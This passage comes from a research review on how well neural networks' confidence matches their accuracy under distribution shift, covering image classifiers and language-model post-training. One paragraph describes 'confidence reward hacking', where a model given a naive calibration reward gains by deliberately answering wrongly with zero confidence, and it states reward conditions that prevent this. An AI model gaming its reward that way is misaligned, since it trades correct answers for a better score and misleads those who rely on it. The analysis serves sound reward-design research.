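The comparisons between older and newer classifiers varied architecture, data and training together. Su and colleagues came closer to the ideal design. Each of their photographs has a broad label, such as dog, and a narrow one, such as a breed. They trained their networks from random weights, using only the broad labels. The test photographs show either the varieties used in training or other varieties of the same categories, so every photograph has a correct answer among the network's classes. They did not use the unfamiliar varieties for training, for choosing the final version of the network or for the standard recalibration.

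The opening example came from the main dataset, ImageNet-25, which has 3,872 unfamiliar varieties. On these, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 30.3 percentage points, but its confidence fell by only 11.2. ECE rose in all 22 combinations of network and dataset, by 5 to 28 points. The smallest rises were on iNaturalist, where networks trained on 3,427 species sorted living things into 25 biological orders, and the unfamiliar varieties were new species.

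The networks' confidence had errors in both its overall level and its ranking of answers. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for separating ResNet-50's right answers from its wrong ones fell from 0.931 on familiar varieties to 0.783 on unfamiliar ones.

A single temperature corrected most of the error in the overall level of confidence on unfamiliar varieties, even though these networks, unlike those in the Office-Home control, had not trained on any images from the new domain. As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on labelled photographs of the unfamiliar varieties, which reduced ECE on them to between 2 and 5 points. However, the required temperature was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar varieties, and using it on familiar varieties raised their ECE to about 10 points. A user would therefore have to know which photographs showed unfamiliar varieties before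 applying it.

### Corruption with the same loss of accuracy

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence always lags this far behind when a network loses 30 points of accuracy. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to photographs of the familiar varieties. For each kind, they interpolated between strengths to estimate how much ResNet-50's confidence would fall when corruption lowered its accuracy as much as the unfamiliar varieties did. They averaged these estimates over every kind of corruption that could lower accuracy that much, which left 14 kinds for ImageNet-25, 11 for each of two smaller ImageNet datasets, and only 3 for iNaturalist.

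| Dataset | Confidence lost to unfamiliar varieties (points) | Confidence lost to corruption (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | 9.9 | 17.3 |

The first figure for ImageNet-25 differs slightly from the 11.2 above because the two comparisons use slightly different reference photographs.

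In this control, the same readout lowered confidence much more for damaged photographs. This shows that the network's confidence is not stuck at a high value, and that the size of the drop does not depend only on how much accuracy the network loses. The network was overconfident on the damaged photographs too, since its accuracy on ImageNet-25 fell by about 30 points and its confidence by fewer than 19.

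The comparison shows that the network's confidence responds differently to blur and to unfamiliar animals, but an ideal learner's confidence might too. Blur removes evidence for every category, so a classifier's scores may move closer together without any separate mechanism for detecting blur. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain strong evidence for the wrong category. If every striped animal in training was a cat, a learner has some reason to be confident that a new striped animal is a cat.

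### Distance in feature space

Su and colleagues next tested whether they could detect photographs of unfamiliar varieties by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from each photograph's features to the nearest category. The AUROC was 0.453 on ImageNet-25 and 0.456 to 0.473 on the other three datasets. Values below 0.5 mean that photographs of unfamiliar varieties tended to be slightly closer to a familiar category's centre than new photographs of familiar varieties were. Su and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse within each category.

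The features can't have merged completely, though. On ImageNet-25, low confidence alone separated unfamiliar from familiar varieties with an AUROC of 0.723. The AUROC was still 0.684 among photographs the network classified correctly, so its additional mistakes on unfamiliar varieties don't fully explain the separation. The network calculates its confidence from the final features, so those features must contain at least this much information about novelty, which the distance score missed.

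A probe trained on both kinds of photograph would give a better estimate of how much information the features hold, but Su and colleagues didn't train one. Confidence alone is too weak a signal to be much use. On the three ImageNet datasets, a confidence threshold that flags 5% of familiar photographs flags only 12% to 16% of unfamiliar ones.

### The number of varieties in training

Individual categories differed widely from the average. ImageNet-25 has 117 familiar breeds of dog, and ECE was 1.4 points on those and 2.2 on unfamiliar breeds. It has only three familiar varieties of big cat, and on unfamiliar ones accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, little better than guessing among 25 categories, while ECE reached 80.6 points. Across all 25 categories, those with more familiar varieties tended to show less overconfidence on unfamiliar ones (rank correlation −0.82).

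In a regression that included the number of varieties, accuracy on familiar varieties did not help to predict overconfidence, which is evidence against the explanation that categories with few varieties are simply harder. A more serious problem is that the correlation can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, because categories with more varieties also have more photographs. The training set has almost 1,300 photographs per variety on average, which would give dogs about 150,000 and fungi, with a single variety, about 1,300.

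The controlled experiment is therefore the most important in the paper. Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one, two, three or four varieties per category while keeping the number of photographs per category fixed. Two columns in the table are derived from their figures on the assumption that nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, as it was in the main experiment.

| Varieties per category | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | Rise in ECE (points) | Implied confidence, unfamiliar (%) | Confidence drop ÷ accuracy drop |
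|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 30.6 | 59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 28.9 | 68 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 23.8 | 72 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 22.6 | 72 | 0.44 |

Widening the coverage of the training photographs, while keeping their number, the architecture and the loss the same, removed about a quarter of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) under distribution shift. That part of the miscalibration is therefore an effect of the training data, and a fixed inability to represent uncertainty can't explain it.

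The calibration gap on unfamiliar varieties shrank because accuracy rose more than confidence. As the network trained on more varieties, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, while its confidence rose from about 59% to 72%. Between familiar and unfamiliar varieties, confidence fell by a little over 0.4 points for each point that accuracy fell, however many varieties the network had trained on. Training on more varieties seems to have helped the network generalise, but there is no sign that it made the network's confidence respond better to unfamiliar varieties.

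The exact numbers are also only a rough guide, because each row comes from one training run. The change from three varieties to four is small, and five of the 25 categories have fewer than four familiar varieties in the dataset, so they couldn't have had four in the last row.

The experiment also leaves out a simple way to use the extra varieties. Training data with only one variety per category can't show how accuracy changes between varieties. With four, researchers could train a network on three, test it on the fourth and use the loss of accuracy to choose a temperature for unfamiliar varieties. Su and colleagues' standard recalibration used new photographs of familiar varieties, so it could not capture this loss. Holding out whole varieties might supply much of the missing correction if they were about as unusual as the ones the network was later used on. Researchers would still need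 a way to decide when to apply the correction.

### Starting from a pretrained network

In another control, Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, froze its features and trained a new readout for the 25 categories.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Drop in confidence (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
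| Rise in ECE (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence drop ÷ accuracy drop | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| AUROC of feature distance for novelty | 0.453 | 0.747 |

Accuracy fell almost as much here as before, but confidence fell further, and distance in feature space became useful for telling many unfamiliar varieties from familiar ones. Both networks are ResNet-50s, so a limit of the architecture doesn't explain the poor feature distances in the one trained from scratch.

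For corrupted photographs, the ratio of the confidence drop to the accuracy drop was 0.76 for the network trained from scratch and 0.56 for the frozen network. (The matched comparison implies about 0.61 for the network trained from scratch, so Su and colleagues evidently calculated this ratio differently.) Pretraining brought the responses to novelty and corruption closer together partly by making confidence less responsive to corruption.

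It isn't clear which part of the pretraining helped. The pretrained network had learned narrow labels instead of broad ones, had trained on many more photographs, and had trained in two stages. A control on three other datasets suggests that narrow labels and two-stage training aren't enough. Su and colleagues first trained networks on the narrow labels of the familiar varieties, then froze their features and trained a readout for the broad labels. Compared with ordinary training, this changed the rise in ECE by between −5.4 and +3.0 points, when the rises were roughly 20 to 30 points. The additional photographs and classes are therefore the more likely cause of the improvement on ImageNet-25, though nobody ran the control on that dataset.

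The unfamiliar varieties in ImageNet-25 come from a larger version of ImageNet and are not among the 1,000 classes used for pretraining, so the pretrained network probably had not already learned to recognise them. The remaining 12.8 points have several possible explanations. The features may still miss some differences between varieties, or the readout may not use differences that the features contain, because it was trained only on familiar varieties. It is also possible that the available photographs did not contain enough information for any learner to predict how much accuracy would fall.

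### Foundation models on eight tasks

Pretraining also helped in a much larger comparison. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, four of them medical. The shifts were natural, such as a different brand of mammography scanner or a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently. Some networks started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for use on many tasks. The foundation models included DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and CLIP, trained on images and their captions.

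Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method was used. The choice of loss made no consistent difference after recalibration. Before recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which both penalise overconfidence, gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared two ViT-Base networks, one trained from scratch and one that started from DINOv2's weights, and the second was better calibrated. Size doesn't explain the difference, because both networks are the same size and, among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. This is good evidence that the architecture can support better calibration under shift than ordinary training on the task produces.

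The pretraining result is weaker evidence about novelty. The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, and their ECE under shift may have fallen mainly for that reason, as it did when Su and colleagues added varieties. Testing this would require measuring the drops in confidence and accuracy separately, or comparing networks that lost the same amount of accuracy. Pretraining also changed the number of images and the training objective, as well as the coverage.

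### Whether the unseen classes were really unseen

Two of the eight tasks, Living17 and Entity30, test new varieties of ImageNet categories, and Living17 is also one of Su and colleagues' datasets. A foundation model may already have trained on images of these varieties. *DINOv2* (2023) describes how its developers built much of the pretraining set by searching a huge collection of images for the nearest matches to existing datasets, including a search for four matches to each image in ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes this set as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks".

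If the pretraining set did contain the new varieties, better calibration on them would still be an effect of the training data. It would show that an architecture can be well calibrated on these photographs when its training data include those varieties, but it would provide little evidence about calibration on varieties absent from all of a network's training.

Contamination is less likely for the medical tasks. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) argues that a search for images resembling everyday photographs would have found few or no medical scans. But Roschewitz and colleagues' medical averages also include BiomedCLIP, a foundation model pretrained on biomedical images. A cleaner comparison would use DINOv2 alone on those tasks.

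The measured calibration gap could also be smaller than the true one. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that popular test sets of supposedly new classes contain some images of the familiar ImageNet classes. If the same is true of Su and colleagues' unfamiliar varieties, some of the test photographs were easier than their labels imply.

### When more relevant pretraining made calibration worse

Pretraining on images closer to the task doesn't always help. In the satellite study, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident under cloud than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues checked whether this was because the two groups used different colour bands. The difference was slightly larger on the two datasets where every encoder received the same ordinary colour images. There, the ECE at the third level of cloud was 0.44 for the encoders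 pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 0.25 for the others. On clear images, the ECEs were 0.023 and 0.024.

The satellite-pretrained encoders' features also varied mainly along fewer directions, about 13 compared with about 31 for the other group. When corruption moved an image's features further, confidence barely changed in the satellite-pretrained group (a rank correlation of −0.07) and fell somewhat more clearly in the other (−0.17). Training an encoder to produce similar features when an image changes slightly could produce both results.

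However, the groups differed in their training objectives as well as their images. Most of the satellite encoders had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, while most of the others had learned to classify photographs. To separate the effect of the images from that of the objective, researchers would have to train one architecture with one objective on each collection. Until then, it is too general to conclude that pretraining improves calibration, because the content of the pretraining data and the training objective may both matter.

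### Calibrating with unrelated images

Researchers can also change the data used for calibration and leave the network alone. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures had nothing to do with any of the tasks, so the researchers gave them a label that spreads the probability equally over all $K$ classes. They then chose the temperature that minimised the total cross-entropy:

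$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\Bigl[\sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i;T)\;+\;\sum_j -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x_j;T)\Bigr]$$

The first sum covers the ordinary images $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and the second covers the textures $\tilde x_j$. Confident predictions on textures make the second sum large, which pushes the temperature up.

For networks trained from scratch, calibrators that used textures gave the best results under shift on all eight tasks. Whether the textures resembled the task's images made no clear difference. A single temperature can't teach the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so that can't be why the textures helped.

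If a two-class network gives every image a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of familiar images, it needs no correction, so the fitted temperature is 1. If one texture with a target confidence of 0.5 is then added for every ten familiar images, and the network gives the textures a confidence of 0.95 as well, the best single confidence for the combined set is (10 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.5)/11, or 0.91. This requires a temperature of about 1.28, which lowers the confidence equally for every image. On shifted images with an accuracy of 70%, overconfidence falls from 25 to 21 points, but on familiar images the network becomes underconfident by 4 points.

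The results fit this account. Calibration on familiar images often got worse when calibration under shift improved. Setting a separate temperature for each image worked no better than using a single temperature once both methods used textures. For ensembles of networks, adding textures often made calibration under shift worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried a calibrator that adjusts the temperature according to the distance between an image's features and those of familiar images. It improved calibration considerably on the mammography task, had little effect on several other tasks, including Living17, and sometimes made calibration worse. The small effect on Living17 is what one would expect from Su and colleagues' result, since feature distance can't help set the temperature if it is no larger for unfamiliar varieties.

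### Stopping training early

A network's calibration also depends on how long it trains on the same data. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues argue that ordinary training first gives a network useful uncertainty estimates and then removes them. They report that ECE on familiar images reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The pattern held for a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a fine-tuned language model. Early in training, the ResNet-50 classified some images with low confidence, but it gradually came to give them almost the same high confidence as the others.

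As a remedy, Xie and colleagues save a copy of the early network, then train again with two extra terms in the loss. One penalises predictions that move away from the early network's predictions. The other penalises predictions that move away from probabilities based on how close an image's early features are to each class's average features. As a control, they used a late copy of the network in place of the early one. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 on familiar images, in percentage points.

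| Dataset | Ordinary training | Late copy as reference | Early copy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.36 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.19 | 6.24 | 1.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54 | 3.63 | 1.38 |

The late copy alone gave between 37% and 46% of the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from the extra terms regardless of which network supplies them. The rest depends on using the early copy. Changing the training method while keeping the same architecture and training images therefore made calibration much better, so neither the architecture's limits nor missing data can explain the error this removed.

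The claim that later training removes uncertainty from the features has less support. Xie and colleagues did not train a probe on the late features to check whether they still contained information about likely errors. They showed that predictions based on distances between features became less well calibrated as training went on. But those predictions need a scale, which they recommend fitting on the training images, and a late network classifies those almost perfectly. Predictions for new images could then be overconfident even if the distances still ranked the images well. Jordahn and Olmos's retrained classifiers also suggest that late features can support much lower confidence than the original readout gives.

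The later rise in ECE may depend on the cut in the learning rate, which made each training step smaller, as well as on the length of training. Xie and colleagues took the early copy at the epoch (pass through the training images) when they first cut the learning rate. This was epoch 60 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and epoch 40 on Tiny-ImageNet. Repeating the experiment with the cut at a different epoch would separate the two effects.

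The improvement partly carried over to shifted images. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption. It was only slightly better than ordinary training at detecting images from other datasets, with an average AUROC gain of 0.013. Xie and colleagues compared plain early and late networks only on familiar data, so they haven't established whether an early network's confidence responds better to shift or is simply lower.

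## Varying the training of language models

Most researchers cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch several times on different text. Instead, they compare one model before and after further training, or change the questions on which a model learns to predict its own accuracy. Both methods keep the architecture fixed, so a change in calibration must come from the training.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

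A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimising cross-entropy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why this should produce calibrated answers. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.70 on a large group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.60, and raising the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, would reduce the average loss by

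$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.70}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.30}\approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

Some adjustments are hard to learn because a model writes its answer one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must estimate its likely answer before it starts writing. This is feasible for a question about the capital of France, but much harder for a maths problem that needs many steps of working.

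The argument also applies only to questions that are well represented in the pretraining text. If a type of question makes up a millionth of that text, correcting the same overconfidence on it lowers the average loss by only about 0.00000002, so the training signal for correcting it is very weak. Pretraining can still improve calibration on unfamiliar text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models, on text from new domains and found that their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of baseline models.

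Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation in over 650 experiments on trivia and maths, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

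Base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the samples. This fits the explanation, since a model can't easily predict its final answer before working through the problem.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Developers usually train a base model further to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of imitating text. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that gives the more promising answer with probability $q$ earns on average

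$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

The reward is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the model to give that answer every time, although it is right only 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would have been lowest at $q=0.6$.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 made it well known that post-training can harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that this happens on multiple-choice questions even when accuracy improves. According to the same overview, instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, so confidence can depend on things other than correctness.

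Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, can harm a model's calibration, but some of the harm is an error of scale that adjusting the temperature can correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature adjustment can't correct.

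Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models shows that calibration depends on the type of post-training. Their post-trained models were often overconfident, but of three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. The DPO stage also added new data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the loss.

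*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy lowered calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. The architecture therefore allows much better calibration than some kinds of post-training produce.

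After post-training, a model's verbal confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found this in 2023 for models trained with RLHF, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Kumaran later found that verbal ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than output probabilities. The two findings are compatible because verbal confidence can be closer to accuracy overall and still rank answers less well.

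### Models trained to predict whether they know the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question, added a new output to the model, and trained the whole model to predict the share of right answers. The prediction could change with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

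They trained one version of this model on trivia alone and another on four tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
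| Grade-school maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The maths problems were new to both versions, so the last row is the best test of whether wider training improves performance on an unfamiliar task. The ranking improved considerably, but the level of confidence was still wrong, going from mostly underconfident in the trivia version to overconfident in the four-task version.

Kadavath and colleagues didn't hold the number of training questions fixed, and arithmetic is closely related to the maths problems. The improvement could therefore have come from more variety, more data or data that was more like the maths problems.

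Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the predictions only reflected how hard a question was for any model. They compared two models with the same architecture but different pretraining text, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's predicted chance of success was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. The predictions are therefore partly specific to the model, but the effect is small.

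### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, then rewarded it with

$$R=r-(q-r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns most by giving its best answer and stating the true chance that it is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derived the same reward by averaging over users who tolerate different levels of risk.

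Other rewards for calibration can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the reward were only $-(q-r)^2$, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average by stating a confidence of 0.6. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it can happen on practical datasets. If a right answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, a reward avoids the problem when

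$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+)$$

The condition on the slopes makes the true probability the best confidence to state. The condition at zero ensures that a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one, even when confidence is close to zero. Damani and colleagues' reward satisfies both conditions. Adding a logarithmic score to a reward of 1 for correctness does not satisfy both, because the penalty for a right answer then grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

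Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets of trivia, maths, science and common sense. The table compares their reward with an ordinary reward for correctness. It also includes a classifier, a second copy of the base model that they trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

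| Source of confidence | ECE, familiar task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, familiar task | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The base model's verbal confidence was poorly calibrated, although base models can be well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by sampling answers. Rewarding calibration corrected the verbal confidence almost completely on the familiar task. ECE was seven times as high on the other tasks, but AUROC hardly changed. The ranking the model had learned therefore carried over to other kinds of question, and its remaining error was mostly in the level of confidence.

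The model also showed direct evidence of overconfidence on the unfamiliar tasks. When it gave several different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty accounts for only part of the improvement. Without this reasoning, the calibration-trained model still had an ECE of 0.26 on the other tasks. The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.39 even with the reasoning. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model both to answer and to judge its answers may also help, but they didn't test this separately.

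*CALIBER* (2026) rewards confidence stated both before and after the reasoning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence from the reasoning and the final answer.

Verbal confidence can still be far off in commercial models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025. Their ECE ranged from 0.27 to 0.62 on two tasks, rating how funny edited headlines are and rating how much control a text's emotion conveys. Fitting a correction on labelled examples of the same task reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.031. This corrects the overall level of confidence but does not necessarily improve how confidence ranks the answers.

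### Predicting accuracy on new topics

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from training to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions on arithmetic, medicine, science and other academic subjects. The models answered without reasoning step by step.

For each dataset, the researchers put whole topics in either the training set or the test set. For example, models trained on subjects such as physics and law were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The medical test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. They chose the splits so that accuracy was similar on training and test topics, so the experiment mainly tests how well confidence ranks questions rather than how it responds to a fall in accuracy.

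They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They then trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations, and slightly adjusted the model's weights, to predict this probability before the model answered. On the test topics, verbal confidence without training had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73.

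The researchers also replaced a verbal report with a probe, so the rise can't be attributed to training alone. Other probing experiments have found that activations can contain information that a model's verbal confidence lacks. Fitting a linear probe to each original model, with the model's weights frozen, would have separated the effect of the probe from that of the additional training.

### Accuracy and output consistency

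Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. For $K$ options and an answer distribution with entropy $H(p)$, it is

$$C=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log K}$$

Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if every option is equally likely. Accuracy and consistency usually rise together in a competent model, because its most probable option is usually right. But a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has high consistency and low accuracy. The table illustrates this for a question with four options, the first of which is correct.

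| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A predictor that used only consistency would give the first and last questions the same score, even though the model almost always gets one right and the other wrong.

This is close to what happened on the medical questions. The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy on many questions was lower. A predictor that used only consistency would have the same floor, because it would give its lowest score to questions on which the model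 was guessing.

On arithmetic, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions. The test set consisted of multiplications by one-digit numbers, while the training set included additions and subtractions of similar size as well as harder multiplications.

Yax and colleagues did several further analyses to find out whether similarity to the training questions explains the difference:

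- They tested every trained model on all the datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy better than consistency on arithmetic, but the reverse was true on the academic and medical questions.
- They measured each test question's distance from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).
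- They followed the predictions through training. Consistency tracking appeared early. On the academic and medical datasets, predictions later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency more closely on the test topics.
- They repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Consistency tracking remained, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost vanished.

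The middle-layer result makes it less likely that the probe was only detecting consistency in activations that were about to become the output. The distance analysis is weaker evidence because it pools very different datasets, and other differences between them could explain part of the correlation. The cross-dataset tests are more convincing, since the same trained models tracked accuracy on one dataset and consistency on others.

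This reliance on consistency could cause overconfidence under distribution shift. Suppose when a model strongly favours one option, it is right 80% of the time on familiar topics but only 50% of the time on a new one. A predictor that learned to give such answers a confidence of 0.80 would be calibrated on familiar topics and overconfident by 30 percentage points on the new one. Yax and colleagues reported correlations rather than calibration errors, so they did not measure how often this happens.

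### Training on artificial uncertainty

A probe can't learn to recognise errors if the model rarely makes any on the training questions. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried to supply the missing examples by temporarily making a model worse. One method was dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. The other was unlearning, in which further training raises the model's loss on chosen questions.

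They trained probes on the weakened models using about 1,000 easy questions, then applied the probes to the original models on harder ones. The table gives results for science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, using probes that read the activations after the model's answer.

| Model | ECE: ordinary probe | ECE: unlearning | ECE: dropout | AUROC: ordinary probe | AUROC: unlearning | AUROC: dropout |
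|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4 | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.732 | 0.676 | 0.694 |

Calibration improved greatly, but ranking generally did not. Across two hard datasets, three models and two probe positions, dropout raised the AUROC in 6 of 12 cases and unlearning in 4. Hager and colleagues liken their method to recalibration that doesn't need hard calibration data.

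Results on easy questions also suggest that dropout mostly lowered confidence in general. It raised ECE on these questions in five of six cases. In Phi-4, the ECE of the probe that read activations before the answer rose from 0.065 to 0.267. Phi-4 answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, so the probe could have been overconfident by at most about 2 points on average, and nearly all of the error must have been underconfidence.

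These probes therefore provide little evidence of a general signal for confident errors. The weakened models may mainly have produced examples of hesitation, and probes trained on them would then detect hesitation rather than mistakes that a model makes consistently. Testing this would require measuring the probes' AUROC only on questions where the original model strongly favours one option.

### Whether models have a general signal of confident errors

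Yax and colleagues suggest that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from a model's internals. Pretraining text contains false statements, and a model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. If its activations are the same in both cases, no probe or readout can separate them. Cheang and colleagues found that some wrong answers have nearly the same hidden states as right ones, which supports this view. Even if the view is correct, the architecture is not necessarily the cause, because the pretraining text may never have indicated that the statement was false. In that case, any learner would have had the same problem.

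It is also possible that the models had a usable signal but their training didn't teach them to find it. Yax and colleagues trained each model on only one dataset, and the model could reduce its loss by learning which particular questions and topics it was good at. Kadavath and colleagues' model predicted its success on unfamiliar maths problems better after training on four tasks than after training on trivia alone. Damani and colleagues' model also kept its ability to rank answers on new tasks. But neither group tested consistent errors separately, so these models may only have become better at recognising hesitation.

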